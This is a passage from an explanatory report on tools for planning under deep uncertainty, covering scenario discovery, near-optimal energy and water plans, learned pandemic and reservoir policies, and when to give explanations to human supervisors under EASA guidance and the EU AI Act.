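|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Flow down and demand up by more than 13% | 320 | 190 | 95% | 59% |
| Flow down and demand up by more than 17% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Flow down and demand up by more than 20%, and reservoir late | 80 | 80 | 40% | 100% |

The best choice depends on what the board will use the box for. If the directors want to know whether the plan is safe, coverage matters more, because they won't hear about failures outside the box. If they want a trigger for building the pipeline, density matters more, because a false alarm would cost millions.

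A box can also partly make up for slow feedback, because the company can measure river flow and demand every year and check whether they are moving toward the box.

### A renewable energy standard

Bryant and Lempert used scenario discovery to look for the futures in which a proposed renewable energy standard for the United States would be especially expensive. The uncertain factors included the supply of biomass, the cost of making fuel from plant cellulose, and how strongly demand responds to price.

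EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a widely used software package, repeats the analysis on the original data. The policy was expensive in 89 of the 882 simulated futures. PRIM's first search ended with a box of 45 futures, all expensive, so its density is 100 per cent. However, its coverage is only 51 per cent, and it restricts six factors. A legislator would have to keep six conditions in mind and would still miss 44 expensive futures. An analyst would probably show the legislator an earlier box from the same search, which has fewer conditions but includes a few futures that were not expensive.

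The conditions are also worth checking, because they may only describe accidents of the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, a 2018 presentation, lists this overfitting among PRIM's weaknesses. It shows how often each of nine factors in the energy problem appeared when the search ran again on resampled data. Each factor appeared only 50 to 70 per cent of the time in boxes that matched the original coverage. In boxes that matched the original density, each appeared at least 80 per cent of the time, so most of those boxes restricted nearly all the factors.

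Bryant and Lempert's remedy is to test each restriction separately. They calculate how likely the box would be to reach its density by chance if that restriction made no difference. Analysts can then discard any box with a restriction that fails the test, so that the board doesn't prepare for a condition unrelated to the failures.

Water planners have since used such boxes to revise plans. According to the website Uncertain Futures, analysts for the 2013 California Water Plan used a PRIM scenario to test other strategies for supplying cities, farms and rivers in the Central Valley.

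### Whether scenarios improve decisions

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested displays on a simulated problem so that they could calculate in advance which strategies were robust, rather than wait decades for results.

Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would meet both economic and environmental goals. They explored the options on a computer dashboard that presented the uncertainty as either a set of scenarios or a forecast. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the options in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of those also performed well across a wide range of futures.

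Both groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found strategies with a high expected value. But people who saw scenarios chose the robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. People who saw the forecast were more likely to say they had imagined a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast display gave concrete probabilities, and these did not seem to help.

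The result supports showing people several futures, but it is narrower than the researchers' original hypothesis. Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, says that scenarios might help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. Both groups explored in similar ways, so the scenarios seem to have changed which option people chose more than how they searched for one.

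The five robust strategies in this experiment also had high expected values, so people could choose a robust strategy without giving up much. A real board often has to give up more. The adaptive plan in the water example costs £10m more than the reservoir alone if the future is mild, and directors who focus on the worst case might pay far more than that for protection they don't need. The experiment can't show whether scenarios help people judge when robustness isn't worth what they give up for it. It also compared scenarios with forecasts, so it doesn't show that a box from PRIM is better than an expert's scenario.

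Parker warns that detailed stories can make a future seem more likely than it is. People may find a hot, urbanised future more believable than a hot future, although the combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. Likewise, adding a restriction to a PRIM box can't make it more probable. Showing the box as ranges without a story might reduce the effect, but a board may find ranges harder to remember.

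Evidence from people who make such decisions is scarce because, as Parker explains, there are few of them, their time is expensive and their tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. In Phadnis's own three field studies, experts judging long-range transport investments preferred more flexible options after using scenarios, which is consistent with the fishery result.

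### Who chooses the futures

People chose the ranges for the 1,000 computer-generated futures in the water example, so the results depend partly on their judgement. If the analysts let river flow fall by up to 60 per cent instead of 30, the share of futures in which the plan fails rises from about 22 per cent to 58 per cent under the same rule, although the plan and the river are unchanged. The best box would probably change too, because a very large fall in flow causes failure whatever happens to demand.

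Advocates of the method can reply that these shares were never meant to be probabilities, and that the useful result is the threshold at which the plan fails. That reply is good only if the board understands it, and directors could easily read "the plan fails in 20 per cent of futures" as a 20 per cent chance of failure. A display should therefore put the ranges next to the result and let directors change them.

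Analysts can also use evidence to limit the ranges. In a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, Robalino and Lempert (2000) varied 30 uncertain inputs and kept only futures in which the model reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. They searched for the most varied set of these futures and found 1,611, whose projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining taxes and subsidies was robust across them. That futures consistent with the past can differ so much is a strong argument against planning for just one.

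Fitting a simulation to past data does not make it include events that have never happened. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) discusses the possibility that people judge whether a future is plausible in much the same way as they judge whether it is probable. If so, people asked for plausible futures will not think far beyond what has already happened. The paper is about narrative scenarios, but people also choose the upper and lower limits of each range in a simulation. Lempert and colleagues' deliberate search for surprises is the best available answer, although it finds only the surprises that a participant can imagine.

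Using several models helps less than it seems to. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* warns that comparing models does not reveal a feature they all share. If every model of the river assumes that the aquifer beneath it refills each winter, no simulation will produce a future in which it doesn't.

### What a box leaves out

A box has straight sides, but failures rarely do. The reservoir plan fails when the fall in flow and the rise in demand add up to more than about 40, so the line between success and failure is a diagonal. If the rule held exactly, boxes would describe it like this:

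| Both changes are more than | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 15% | 88% | 78% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |

None of these boxes shows the director that a smaller rise in demand would make up for a larger fall in flow. That relationship is the most useful fact about the plan, because the company can influence demand but not rainfall.

A variant called PCA-PRIM rotates the data before searching, so that a box can line up with a diagonal. The resulting rules can be harder to understand. A rule such as "the two percentages add up to more than 40" is clear enough, but one that adds rainfall, interest rates and population in different proportions would mean little to most boards. Ter Horst and colleagues report that the method also struggles with categories, such as which party is in government.

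Decision trees are another option. The most common kind, CART, splits the futures repeatedly on one factor at a time. It runs automatically, but usually makes so many splits that the result is hard to read. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a kind of tree that can make diagonal splits, and so fit more flexible shapes, on artificial data where they knew the true shape of the failures. It did not do better than PRIM or CART.

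With two factors, the simplest remedy is to plot all 1,000 futures as dots, colour the failures and draw the box on top. A director would see the diagonal at once. With six factors, no single plot can show all the failures this way, and an analyst has to look for the important pairs of factors.

### Language models as model builders

Everything a board sees depends on the model, and analysts usually need months of meetings to build one by turning people's descriptions into equations. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the first version. The language model identifies the parts of the problem from a description in ordinary language, explores how different groups might see the problem, and combines these views into one model, written as a Python program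 that analysts can run in EMA Workbench. People check and correct the output at every step.

Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two invented problems. One was how to limit the pollution flowing into a lake without giving up too much economic benefit, and the other was how a wind-power producer should bid in an electricity market. ChatGPT produced an acceptable model of each after a few rounds of corrections. The lake problem is a standard test with a public solution, so ChatGPT may have seen the answer during training. This was part of the reason the researchers added the electricity problem, which earlier studies had modelled in different ways.

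These trials can't show how the method would work with a real community whose members disagree. They also started from complete problem descriptions, whereas non-experts often leave things out. Pei and colleagues cite an experiment by Ali and others in which 76 students built conceptual models with help from language models. The students found the language models quick and creative, but also unreliable and sensitive to how requests were worded.

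A mistake at this stage is more serious than mistranslating a question about a single plan. If the program leaves out the regulator's limit on how much water the company may take from the river, so will all 1,000 simulations, and the box will look just as precise. Directors who can't read Python would need a list of the model's assumptions in plain language, and someone who knows the river would have to check the list before the simulations begin.

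Language models might also help widen the range of futures considered, for example by suggesting surprises that the people in the room have missed. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) discusses a related idea, simulating the experts themselves. However, ten simulated experts that run on one language model share the same training data, so their opinions aren't independent. If they all omit the aquifer, their agreement will look like evidence that it doesn't matter.

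## Plans for years or decades: showing alternatives, trade-offs and learned rules

People who agree on the facts about a river can still disagree about how to use its water. Farmers want it for irrigation, a power company wants it for turbines, and a city downstream wants the reservoir kept half empty so it can hold floodwater. An automated planner ranks plans by a formula called the objective function, and an "optimal" plan is only the best one according to that formula. Whoever writes the formula therefore settles these disagreements before the software runs.

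Suppose one rule for operating a dam leads to £1m of flood damage every year, while another leads to none in 99 years out of 100 and £90m in the remaining year. A planner that minimises expected damage chooses the second rule, because its average is £0.9m a year. Many people living downstream would choose the first. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, warn that minimising expected flood damage may not prevent severe floods, and recommend testing several versions of the objectives.

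Energy planning has the same problem. *Enabling agency* (2023) criticises most models of multi-country energy systems for minimising only total cost, as if all the countries shared one goal. Whitacre and colleagues point out that reducing many results to one score can let the decision maker's bias into the calculation.

Explaining the winning plan doesn't reveal this bias. If a resident asks why the dam's rule allows a £90m flood, the answer "because it has the lowest expected damage" is correct but assumes the judgement the resident would dispute. For these plans to be transparent, several parties must be able to see and challenge that judgement. One way is to show them other plans that score almost as well.

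### Plans that cost almost the same

Modelling to generate alternatives is a method for finding such plans. It dates from the late 1970s, according to Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*. The software first finds the lowest possible cost, C\*. It then searches for plans that are as different as possible from those it has already found, subject to

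cost ≤ (1 + ε) × C\*

where ε is the extra cost that people are willing to consider, often 10 per cent.

Suppose an island needs 100 GWh of electricity a year. Onshore wind costs £50,000 per GWh, solar £54,000 and offshore wind £60,000. This simplified example leaves out storage and the weather.

1. The software minimises cost. It chooses onshore wind for everything, at £5.0m a year, so the limit is £5.5m.
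2. It adds a penalty for onshore wind, which dominated the first plan, and searches again.
3. It adds a penalty for solar too, and searches a third time.

| Search | Onshore wind | Solar | Offshore wind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 GWh | 0 | 0 | £5.0m |
| 2 | 0 | 100 GWh | 0 | £5.4m |
| 3 | 50 GWh | 0 | 50 GWh | £5.5m |

The second plan avoids onshore turbines and costs 8 per cent more than the first, so islanders can oppose the turbines without opposing affordable electricity. An islander who saw only the first plan might not realise this. The third search also shows that offshore wind can't supply more than half of the electricity within the budget, so every affordable plan gets at least half from onshore wind, solar or both.

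People can also blend these plans. Averaging the last two gives 25 GWh of onshore wind, 50 of solar and 25 of offshore wind, for £5.45m. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses this property to map near-optimal designs for importing fuels. The software finds the outer boundary of the acceptable designs, and any point inside it is also acceptable. *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (2024) aims to produce feasible blends in real time, which could let people adjust a plan during a meeting. But blending works only if the whole model is convex, which excludes all-or-nothing choices such as whether to build a reservoir, because a blend could include half of one.

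### 441 designs for Europe

Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, applied the method to all of Europe's energy use, including heating, transport and industry. Their model divides the continent into 98 regions and balances supply and demand every two hours for a year. They found 441 carbon-neutral designs within 10 per cent of the lowest cost, and these designs vary widely:

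| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Available residual biofuel used | 0% | 100% |
| Heat demand met by electricity | 4% | 100% |
| Road transport by electric vehicles | 53% | 100% |
| Available wind and solar power wasted | 0% | 6% |

Pickering and colleagues conclude that there are few "must-haves". A government can do without biofuel, or keep gas boilers and burn synthetic methane in them. All the designs use less primary energy than Europe does today, and electric vehicles provide at least 53 per cent of road transport. Every design also requires wind and solar output to grow at least ten times faster than Europe has ever managed in a year. This last result may matter more to a minister than the differences between designs, because the expansion can begin before anyone settles the argument about biofuel.

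The model assumes that Europe imports no energy, so the designs show that Europe could do without imports, but not whether a design with some imports would be better. As with the simulated futures for the reservoir, the share of designs with a given feature isn't a probability, because the software searches for extremes.

The 10 per cent limit is a value judgement, and a smaller limit leaves fewer options. But Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, found that even slightly more expensive designs for European electricity could be better on equality, land use and construction time.

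Large models have too many near-optimal designs for a computer to generate them all. Modellers therefore have to decide whether to look mainly for designs that use different technologies or different locations, and their choice determines which alternatives other people see. *ORACLE* (2025) proposes a method and a metric for exploring all the near-optimal designs rigorously. Such a metric could help the public judge whether a missing alternative is impossible or just hasn't been found.

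### Reading a trade-off display

A near-optimal search starts from cost and treats other goals as reasons to depart from the cheapest plan. Analysts can instead give several goals equal standing and show the trade-offs between them. Suppose a planner offers four rules for operating a dam:

| Rule | Power per year | Floods per century |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 GWh | 4 |
| B | 850 GWh | 2 |
| C | 700 GWh | 1 |
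| D | 800 GWh | 3 |

Rule B produces more power than D and allows fewer floods, so B dominates D. No rule dominates A, B or C. These three form the Pareto front, the set of plans where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. A plan on the front can still be a poor compromise. For example, rule A is on the front because it produces the most power, no matter how much people downstream dislike it.

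The front is most useful for showing how much of one goal must be given up to improve another. Moving from A to B loses 50 GWh a year and prevents two floods a century, while moving from B to C loses another 150 GWh a year and prevents only one more. The people who want the power and the people who fear the floods can then argue about whether preventing one more flood a century is worth losing 150 GWh a year.

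If D is the rule in force today, both groups would gain from switching to B. *Exploring the benefits of integrated energy-water management* (Singh, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case for dams on the Columbia River in North America. The researchers optimised for revenue, less electricity from fossil fuels, river flows that suit migrating salmon, and lower flood peaks. In their simulation, some of the new policies beat current operations on all four goals. That is a good reason to reconsider the current rules, unless they serve a purpose that the four goals omit, such as protecting another fishery.

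Adding goals fixes such omissions but makes the front less selective. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, about 7 of them would be on the front with two goals, 29 with three and 76 with four. Users then need to filter the plans. A common display has a vertical axis for each goal and shows each plan as a line that crosses every axis at the plan's score for that goal. When the user sets a limit on one axis, the plans that break it disappear.

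Pickering and colleagues offer a website where people can filter the designs by preference. Someone who wants little storage, little biofuel and few new power lines can use it to find out which other preferences they would have to give up. In the researchers' own analysis, keeping only designs with low biofuel use removed most of the freedom in other choices. The remaining designs heat buildings mostly with electricity and charge cars when renewable power is plentiful. A design could keep at most four of the nine measures examined close to their lowest values.

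Hard limits can hide good plans, though. If a user caps the cost at £5.4m, they won't see a plan that costs £5.41m, even if it is much better on everything else. An interface could reduce this risk by listing plans that narrowly miss one limit.

Lombardi and Pfenninger propose letting people pick designs they like without asking them why. The software compares each of the most popular designs with the average. If a favourite has over 15 per cent more batteries than average, the next search looks for designs with even more. In a test on a model of Portugal, they began with 260 designs and simulated five preferences, such as low energy imports and little reliance on hydrogen. The second search produced more designs that matched these preferences.

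The test used simulated preferences so that the right answer would be known, which means it can't show whether real people would recognise their wishes in the new designs. Someone might choose a design because it imports little energy, and the software would then add batteries that the person doesn't care about. The method also uses the most frequently chosen designs, so a small village that strongly opposes one wind farm could have no influence on the search.

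### A pandemic policy that people can read

Some planners recommend a rule for responding to events instead of a fixed plan. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce such rules for the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The work was part of the AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce. For each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., a rule determined how strict restrictions would be on a ten-step scale. Another rule determined the federal government's payments to citizens.

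The objective for each government was

F = αH + (1 − α)E

where H scores health, E scores the economy and α sets how much health counts. If strict restrictions score 0.8 on health and 0.4 on the economy, and mild ones score 0.5 and 0.8, the strict policy wins only when α is above about 0.57. The formula therefore gives officials who dislike a recommendation a specific number to argue about.

In the simulation, the learned rules raised the federal government's score by 4.7 per cent compared with real policies. Deaths fell considerably, while average unemployment rose. The rules cut federal payments from $630 billion to $35 billion. But when Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal objective, payments rose to $4.4 trillion. Someone who saw only the $35 billion recommendation could not tell how much it depended on a judgement about the relative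 importance of health and the economy.

The rules are log-linear, which makes them readable. Each input, such as the number of infections, has a weight for each level of strictness. The software adds up the weighted inputs to get a score for each level, and a higher score makes the level more likely.

An invented version with two levels shows how this works. Let the score for strict restrictions be the percentage of people infected minus 0.01 for every day since the start, and let the score for mild restrictions be zero. Then

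probability of strict = e^score ÷ (e^score + 1)

With 2 per cent infected on day 50, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82 per cent. The same infection level on day 300 lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent. An official who reads the weights can see that a second wave would meet a weaker response only because it came later.

Trott and colleagues found this kind of dependence in their own rules, which shifted strongly towards milder restrictions as the days went by. They suggest that a practitioner could retrain the rules to rely less on elapsed time. The readable weights are the policy itself, so they can't differ from it as the decision tree in TAPAS can.

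An official could understand every weight, however, without learning what is wrong with the simulation. The simulated virus never crosses a state border, for example, and each state's population responds to restrictions as if everyone were alike. The researchers fitted the simulation to data from most of 2020, which no government had in March of that year. On data from 2021 that they had not used for fitting, it accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and only 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. The gains held up under most of the errors the researchers deliberately introduced, but they call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the policies.

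### Which information drives a reservoir's releases

Readable rules may perform worse than complicated ones. Vietnam's government wrote if/then guidelines for four large reservoirs in the Red River basin, which protect Hanoi from floods and supply power and irrigation water. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find more flexible rules. The algorithm simulates many versions of a mathematical function that sets each reservoir's release, and keeps those with the best trade-offs. The new rules used the same information as the guidelines and did better on every objective.

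This result is about the written guidelines, which may differ from what experienced operators do. According to the slides for a later talk, *Conflict, Coordination, & Control* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2022), the guidelines leave releases unregulated between the flood season and the dry season. The researchers filled that gap with one of their own optimised policies.

Water managers tend to prefer simple rules because they find flexible ones hard to interpret. Quinn and colleagues therefore measured which information drives each release and how this changes over the year, a method called time-varying sensitivity analysis. If the inputs vary independently, the contribution of one input on a given day is approximately

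(change in release per unit of the input)² × variance of the input

Suppose a rule releases an extra 2 cubic metres a second for every million cubic metres in storage, and an extra 0.5 for every cubic metre a second of inflow. The standard deviations below show how much each input typically varies at that time of year.

| Season | Storage varies by | Inflow varies by | Contribution of storage | Contribution of inflow |
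|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20 million m³ | 40 m³/s | (2 × 20)² = 1,600 (80%) | (0.5 × 40)² = 400 (20%) |
| Flood | 20 million m³ | 160 m³/s | 1,600 (20%) | (0.5 × 160)² = 6,400 (80%) |

An operator could learn from this that the release depends mostly on storage in the dry season and on inflow in the flood season. If the inflow gauge failed during a flood, the operator would know not to rely on the rule. In a real river, storage and inflow often rise together, so the full calculation includes extra terms and the shares are harder to separate.

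Quinn and colleagues found that the important information differed significantly between policies, depending on how each balanced the conflicting goals. If the board switches to a different policy on the Pareto front, operators may therefore need a new explanation.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't show whether a release is right, because a rule can respond strongly to inflow and still release too little. It also describes small changes around typical conditions, so it may mislead in a flood unlike any in the simulation.

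Another approach is to optimise a rule that operators can already read. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) replaces the complicated function with 12 parameters with a physical meaning, such as target water levels in dams. Operators can compare these levels with the ones they would have chosen. An organisation could optimise both kinds of rule and measure the difference in performance. If the readable rule produces only 1 per cent less power with the same flood protection, most boards should probably choose it, because operators are more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

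### Predictions and documentation

Public agencies use machine learning more often to predict than to plan, and predictions are easier to explain than plans. Suppose a housing office has a model that ranks tenants by their risk of eviction. The explanation for one tenant's rank might be two missed rent payments and a recent job loss, which a caseworker can check and correct. But the explanation doesn't cover whether the office should help the tenants at greatest risk or those who would benefit most from help. That choice is a matter of office policy and can't be found by examining the model's inputs.

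Documentation can record such choices. For a policy model, it would ideally list the objective and who set its weights, the options the modellers excluded, the data, the tests and the known failures. Pickering and colleagues published their data, model and results, and Trott and colleagues published their source code and a frank list of limitations. Readers need this information to tell assumptions, such as the absence of energy imports in the European designs, from findings.

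A council member needs the main assumptions in plain words beside the results, even if the code is published for other modellers to check. For the island, the most useful sentence might be "We ruled out plans that cost more than £5.5m a year."

### What the people affected need to know

Operators need to know what a plan will do next and when to intervene. Someone who lives beside a proposed wind farm can't intervene in the plan's operation, but may be able to object before a government approves it. That person needs to know what will happen to their area, who chose the plan's objective, and whether another affordable plan would avoid the harm.

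Totals don't answer the first of these questions well. In the AI Economist simulation, the learned policies raised the federal score but improved the state's own score in only 33 of 51 cases, partly because states lost federal payments. The simulation couldn't show which social groups gained or lost within a state. For the European designs, Pickering and colleagues note that nobody pays the "total system cost". Households buy the cars and heating systems, utilities build the power lines, and industries change their processes, so each group would need to see its own share.

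Maps can show the local effects. Many of the European designs concentrate fuel production in Britain and Ireland, where the wind is strong. One alternative moves it to eastern Europe, but requires new power lines across the continent and all of the available biofuel. Both designs are within 10 per cent of the lowest cost, but residents of either region would learn little from that about the local effects.

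Near-optimal alternatives give objectors better evidence than an explanation of the chosen plan does. On the island, villagers can point out that avoiding onshore turbines adds only £0.4m a year. But if farmers also reject solar panels, the island has to get all its electricity from offshore wind, which costs £6.0m and exceeds the limit. Showing each group only the plan that suits it would hide this conflict, so both groups need to see the full set.

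Researchers have done little to test whether this information would improve real decisions. Lombardi and Pfenninger simulated their stakeholders, and Trott and colleagues say that real use would require input from representative stakeholders. Researchers could set up a planning problem whose objective leaves out one village, without telling participants. They could then show one group of council members and residents a single optimal plan, show another group several near-optimal plans, and count how many people in each group notice the omission.

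## Explaining before the action, after it or on request

A council can spend months comparing plans, but someone supervising ten drones may not have a minute to study one. Organisations often automate work because people are too busy to do it, and those people have little attention left for explanations. Sometimes the explanation can't reach them because an opponent is jamming the radio or a spacecraft is too far away for a conversation.

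Shortening the explanation helps only up to a point. The alternative is displaced transparency, which gives people the information before or after an action instead of during it. Before a mission, they can learn the plan and the reasons for it. Afterwards, they can find out what it did and why, so that they understand the planner better next time.

### What people can infer from an agreed plan

Suppose a supervisor and a planner settle the details of a reconnaissance flight before take-off. The aircraft will spend an hour flying to a search area and an hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will stay another hour to monitor the target. Otherwise it will fly to its exit point.

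Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor has heard nothing. The supervisor still knows roughly where the aircraft is (SAT level 1), that it is going there to search (level 2), and that the search should start in 15 minutes (level 3). Later reports can be very short:

| Time | Report | What the supervisor can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 0:50 | "Ten minutes late" | The search will start at about 1:10 |
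| 1:40 | "Target found" | The aircraft will stay after the search to monitor it |
| 2:15 | "Monitoring" | The search found a target, even if the supervisor missed the earlier report |
| 2:30 | "Fuel leak" | Monitoring will have to end early, and the aircraft needs enough range to get home |

An operator can read the one-word status "Monitoring" in about a quarter of a second, while a 20-word report that adds the reason and the next step takes five seconds. The difference hardly matters for one aircraft, but for ten, the short statuses take 2.5 seconds to read and the longer reports take 50.

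Supervisors need to know the plan to interpret what they see an aircraft doing. Someone who could see the whole area but didn't know the mission couldn't tell whether a circling aircraft was searching, waiting or lost. They also couldn't estimate the delay from a headwind, as a supervisor who knows the schedule can. Planning together therefore achieves some model reconciliation in advance.

A shared plan also makes misunderstandings easier to clear up. If the supervisor expected the aircraft to leave, they can ask "Why are you monitoring?" and get the missing fact, "Target found at 1:40."

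### Debriefing people and debriefing planners

An explanation after one flight can prepare the supervisor for the next. Suppose the planner tends to dismiss doubtful detections to finish sooner. A supervisor who learns this can predict how the aircraft will respond to a blurred shape next time, or change the planner's settings.

The best evidence for explaining afterwards comes from human teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by an average of 0.67 standard deviations over control groups. If scores follow a normal curve, someone with average results after debriefings would do better than about 75 per cent of those without them. The paper's figure of about 25 per cent improvement probably refers to this move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not to teams completing 25 per cent more work.

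This is a large effect, but it may not carry over to planners. Everyone involved can learn when a human team discusses a mistake, but only the operator learns from a planner's explanation. Unless someone also changes the planner's goals, constraints or training, it will probably make the same choice in the same situation again.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a debriefing. They may suppress doubts to agree with the group, or come to accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet. A convincing explanation of why a planner flew close to a helicopter could also lead them to accept that risk if the flight happened to end safely.

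### What can't wait

A plan is useful as an explanation only while it remains accurate. Suppose an aircraft is due to fly 100 km to a search area at 100 km/h, but a headwind slows it to 80 km/h. It will arrive after 75 minutes instead of 60. Seventy minutes into the flight, a supervisor relying on the original plan will believe that the search began ten minutes ago, while the aircraft is still nearly 7 km from the area.

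If the planner reports only delays of more than five minutes, silence could mean either that the flight is on schedule or that the radio is broken. A brief "On schedule" message every 15 minutes would distinguish the two, though it would take a little of the supervisor's attention. Where radio contact is impossible, the supervisor has to treat the plan as a guess that gets less reliable as the flight goes on.

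An explanation given after an action comes too late to prevent a mistake in it, so its value depends on how many similar decisions lie ahead. Suppose a debriefing lowers the share of wrong plans an operator accepts from 40 to 30 per cent. If the planner offers 20 more wrong plans, the operator will accept two fewer of them. A water company's board may choose a reservoir only once, so it needs the explanation before it votes.

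The easiest information to move to a quieter time is what stays the same from one mission to the next, such as how the planner usually chooses, its goals and what it will do if a route closes. Operators need to see anything that has changed since they last looked while they can still act on it, as with a collision-avoidance command.

There is little direct evidence for displaced transparency with planners. In TAPAS, controllers and flow managers valued explanations while learning and rarely consulted them afterwards. This fits the idea, as does the Mars rover team's practice of agreeing on constraints before uplink and reconstructing the rover's decisions after downlink. But neither project compared showing the same information at different times.

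A simple experiment could compare explaining a robot's choice beforehand with explaining it as the robot sets off. The robot might fetch a first-aid kit from one of several rooms off a corridor. Researchers could tell some participants beforehand where the kits are and how the robot chooses between them, and tell others the same things when the robot sets off. They could then count how often each group predicts the robot's choice and catches a wrong one. To test whether the knowledge lasts, they would also need to include situations the explanation didn't cover.

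### The European aviation regulator's guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, covers the timing of explanations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper gives objectives for companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems. These objectives indicate what EASA expects to require, but they are not binding.

Under objective EXP-13, companies should set the amount of detail in an explanation according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Explanations should be concise in urgent situations and can be longer in calm ones. Users should be able to adjust the detail where the system allows customisation (EXP-14). Companies should also define when each explanation will be available (EXP-15) and let users get more explanation on request (EXP-16).

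| When | What EASA suggests |
|---|---|
| Before operation | Train people in how the system works, so that they can interpret its actions themselves |
| Before an action | Inform them if the action will affect the operation, as lowering the landing gear would |
| During an action | Give them strategic information with long-term effects |
| After an action | Explain if there was no time before, if the user asks, or if the designer has planned it |

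EASA calls the knowledge operators gain from training "latent explainability". A pilot who knows that a diversion planner always puts runway length before fuel can work out why it rejected the nearest airport. This is the same idea as displaced transparency and has the same weakness. If an update changes the planner's priorities, the pilot may confidently give a reason that is no longer true. Operators would need to learn about such changes before using the new version.

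EASA also suggests what an explanation might contain, such as the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered and the source of its data. The first two mostly suit training. The circumstances and data can change during a flight, so pilots should be able to see them on the display or call them up with a button. EASA's example is two pilots who need to know whether they are using the same weather source.

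Two other objectives limit how much explanation companies can postpone. EXP-19 calls for timely information about unsafe operating conditions, so that the user can correct them, and EXP-09 calls for recordings good enough to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA expects recordings used in accident investigations to allow an accurate reconstruction of the inputs, the outputs and the system's interactions with its user. Without such a record, a later explanation may be plausible but have little evidence to support it.

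The objectives on timing and detail set no limit in seconds or words, so they leave the difficult judgement to the company. A company could call a 60-word explanation concise, though reading it would take up most of a 20-second decision. To show that an explanation suits an urgent situation, a company would have to test it with pilots or controllers under realistic time pressure, with some wrong recommendations included in the test.

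EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03. It adds reinforcement learning, which the TAPAS planners use, and symbolic AI, which includes many planners that search through explicit goals and actions. It also covers "advanced automation", where the user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present during the operation, explanations can only go to the people who prepare it or review it afterwards.

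EASA announced no specific change to the objectives on timing and detail. It accepted comments until 12 August 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as "proposed", so it had apparently not adopted the new version by then.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two articles on what people need to know about high-risk systems. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limits and arrangements for human oversight.

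Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

Instructions and training can supply much of this knowledge in advance. But oversight during use also requires current information, so a supplier that provided explanations only afterwards would probably not comply.

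The original deadline for many high-risk systems was August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

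Aviation follows a separate route because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed its own specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline for this work, names Issue 02 of the concept paper as its basis, so that paper's objectives on explanations may influence binding rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link the general requirements to existing aviation regulations.

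### Letting the operator ask

Even when some information is shown before or after the action, designers still have to decide how much to show during it. With demand-driven transparency, the planner shows little at first, and the operator opens more information as needed.

Vered and others tested this in a paper in the workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The 36 participants, all students, had to protect sites on land and at sea with unmanned vehicles. For each task, a planner offered two plans, and the participant chose the better one or rejected both.

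The information behind the plans came in three parts: the facts as the planner perceived them, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted, including the uncertainty. In one version of the experiment, participants had to go through the parts in a fixed order, while in the other they could open them as tabs in any order and skip what they didn't need.

| | Fixed order | On demand | p-value |
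|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 50.6% | 55.0% | 0.31 |
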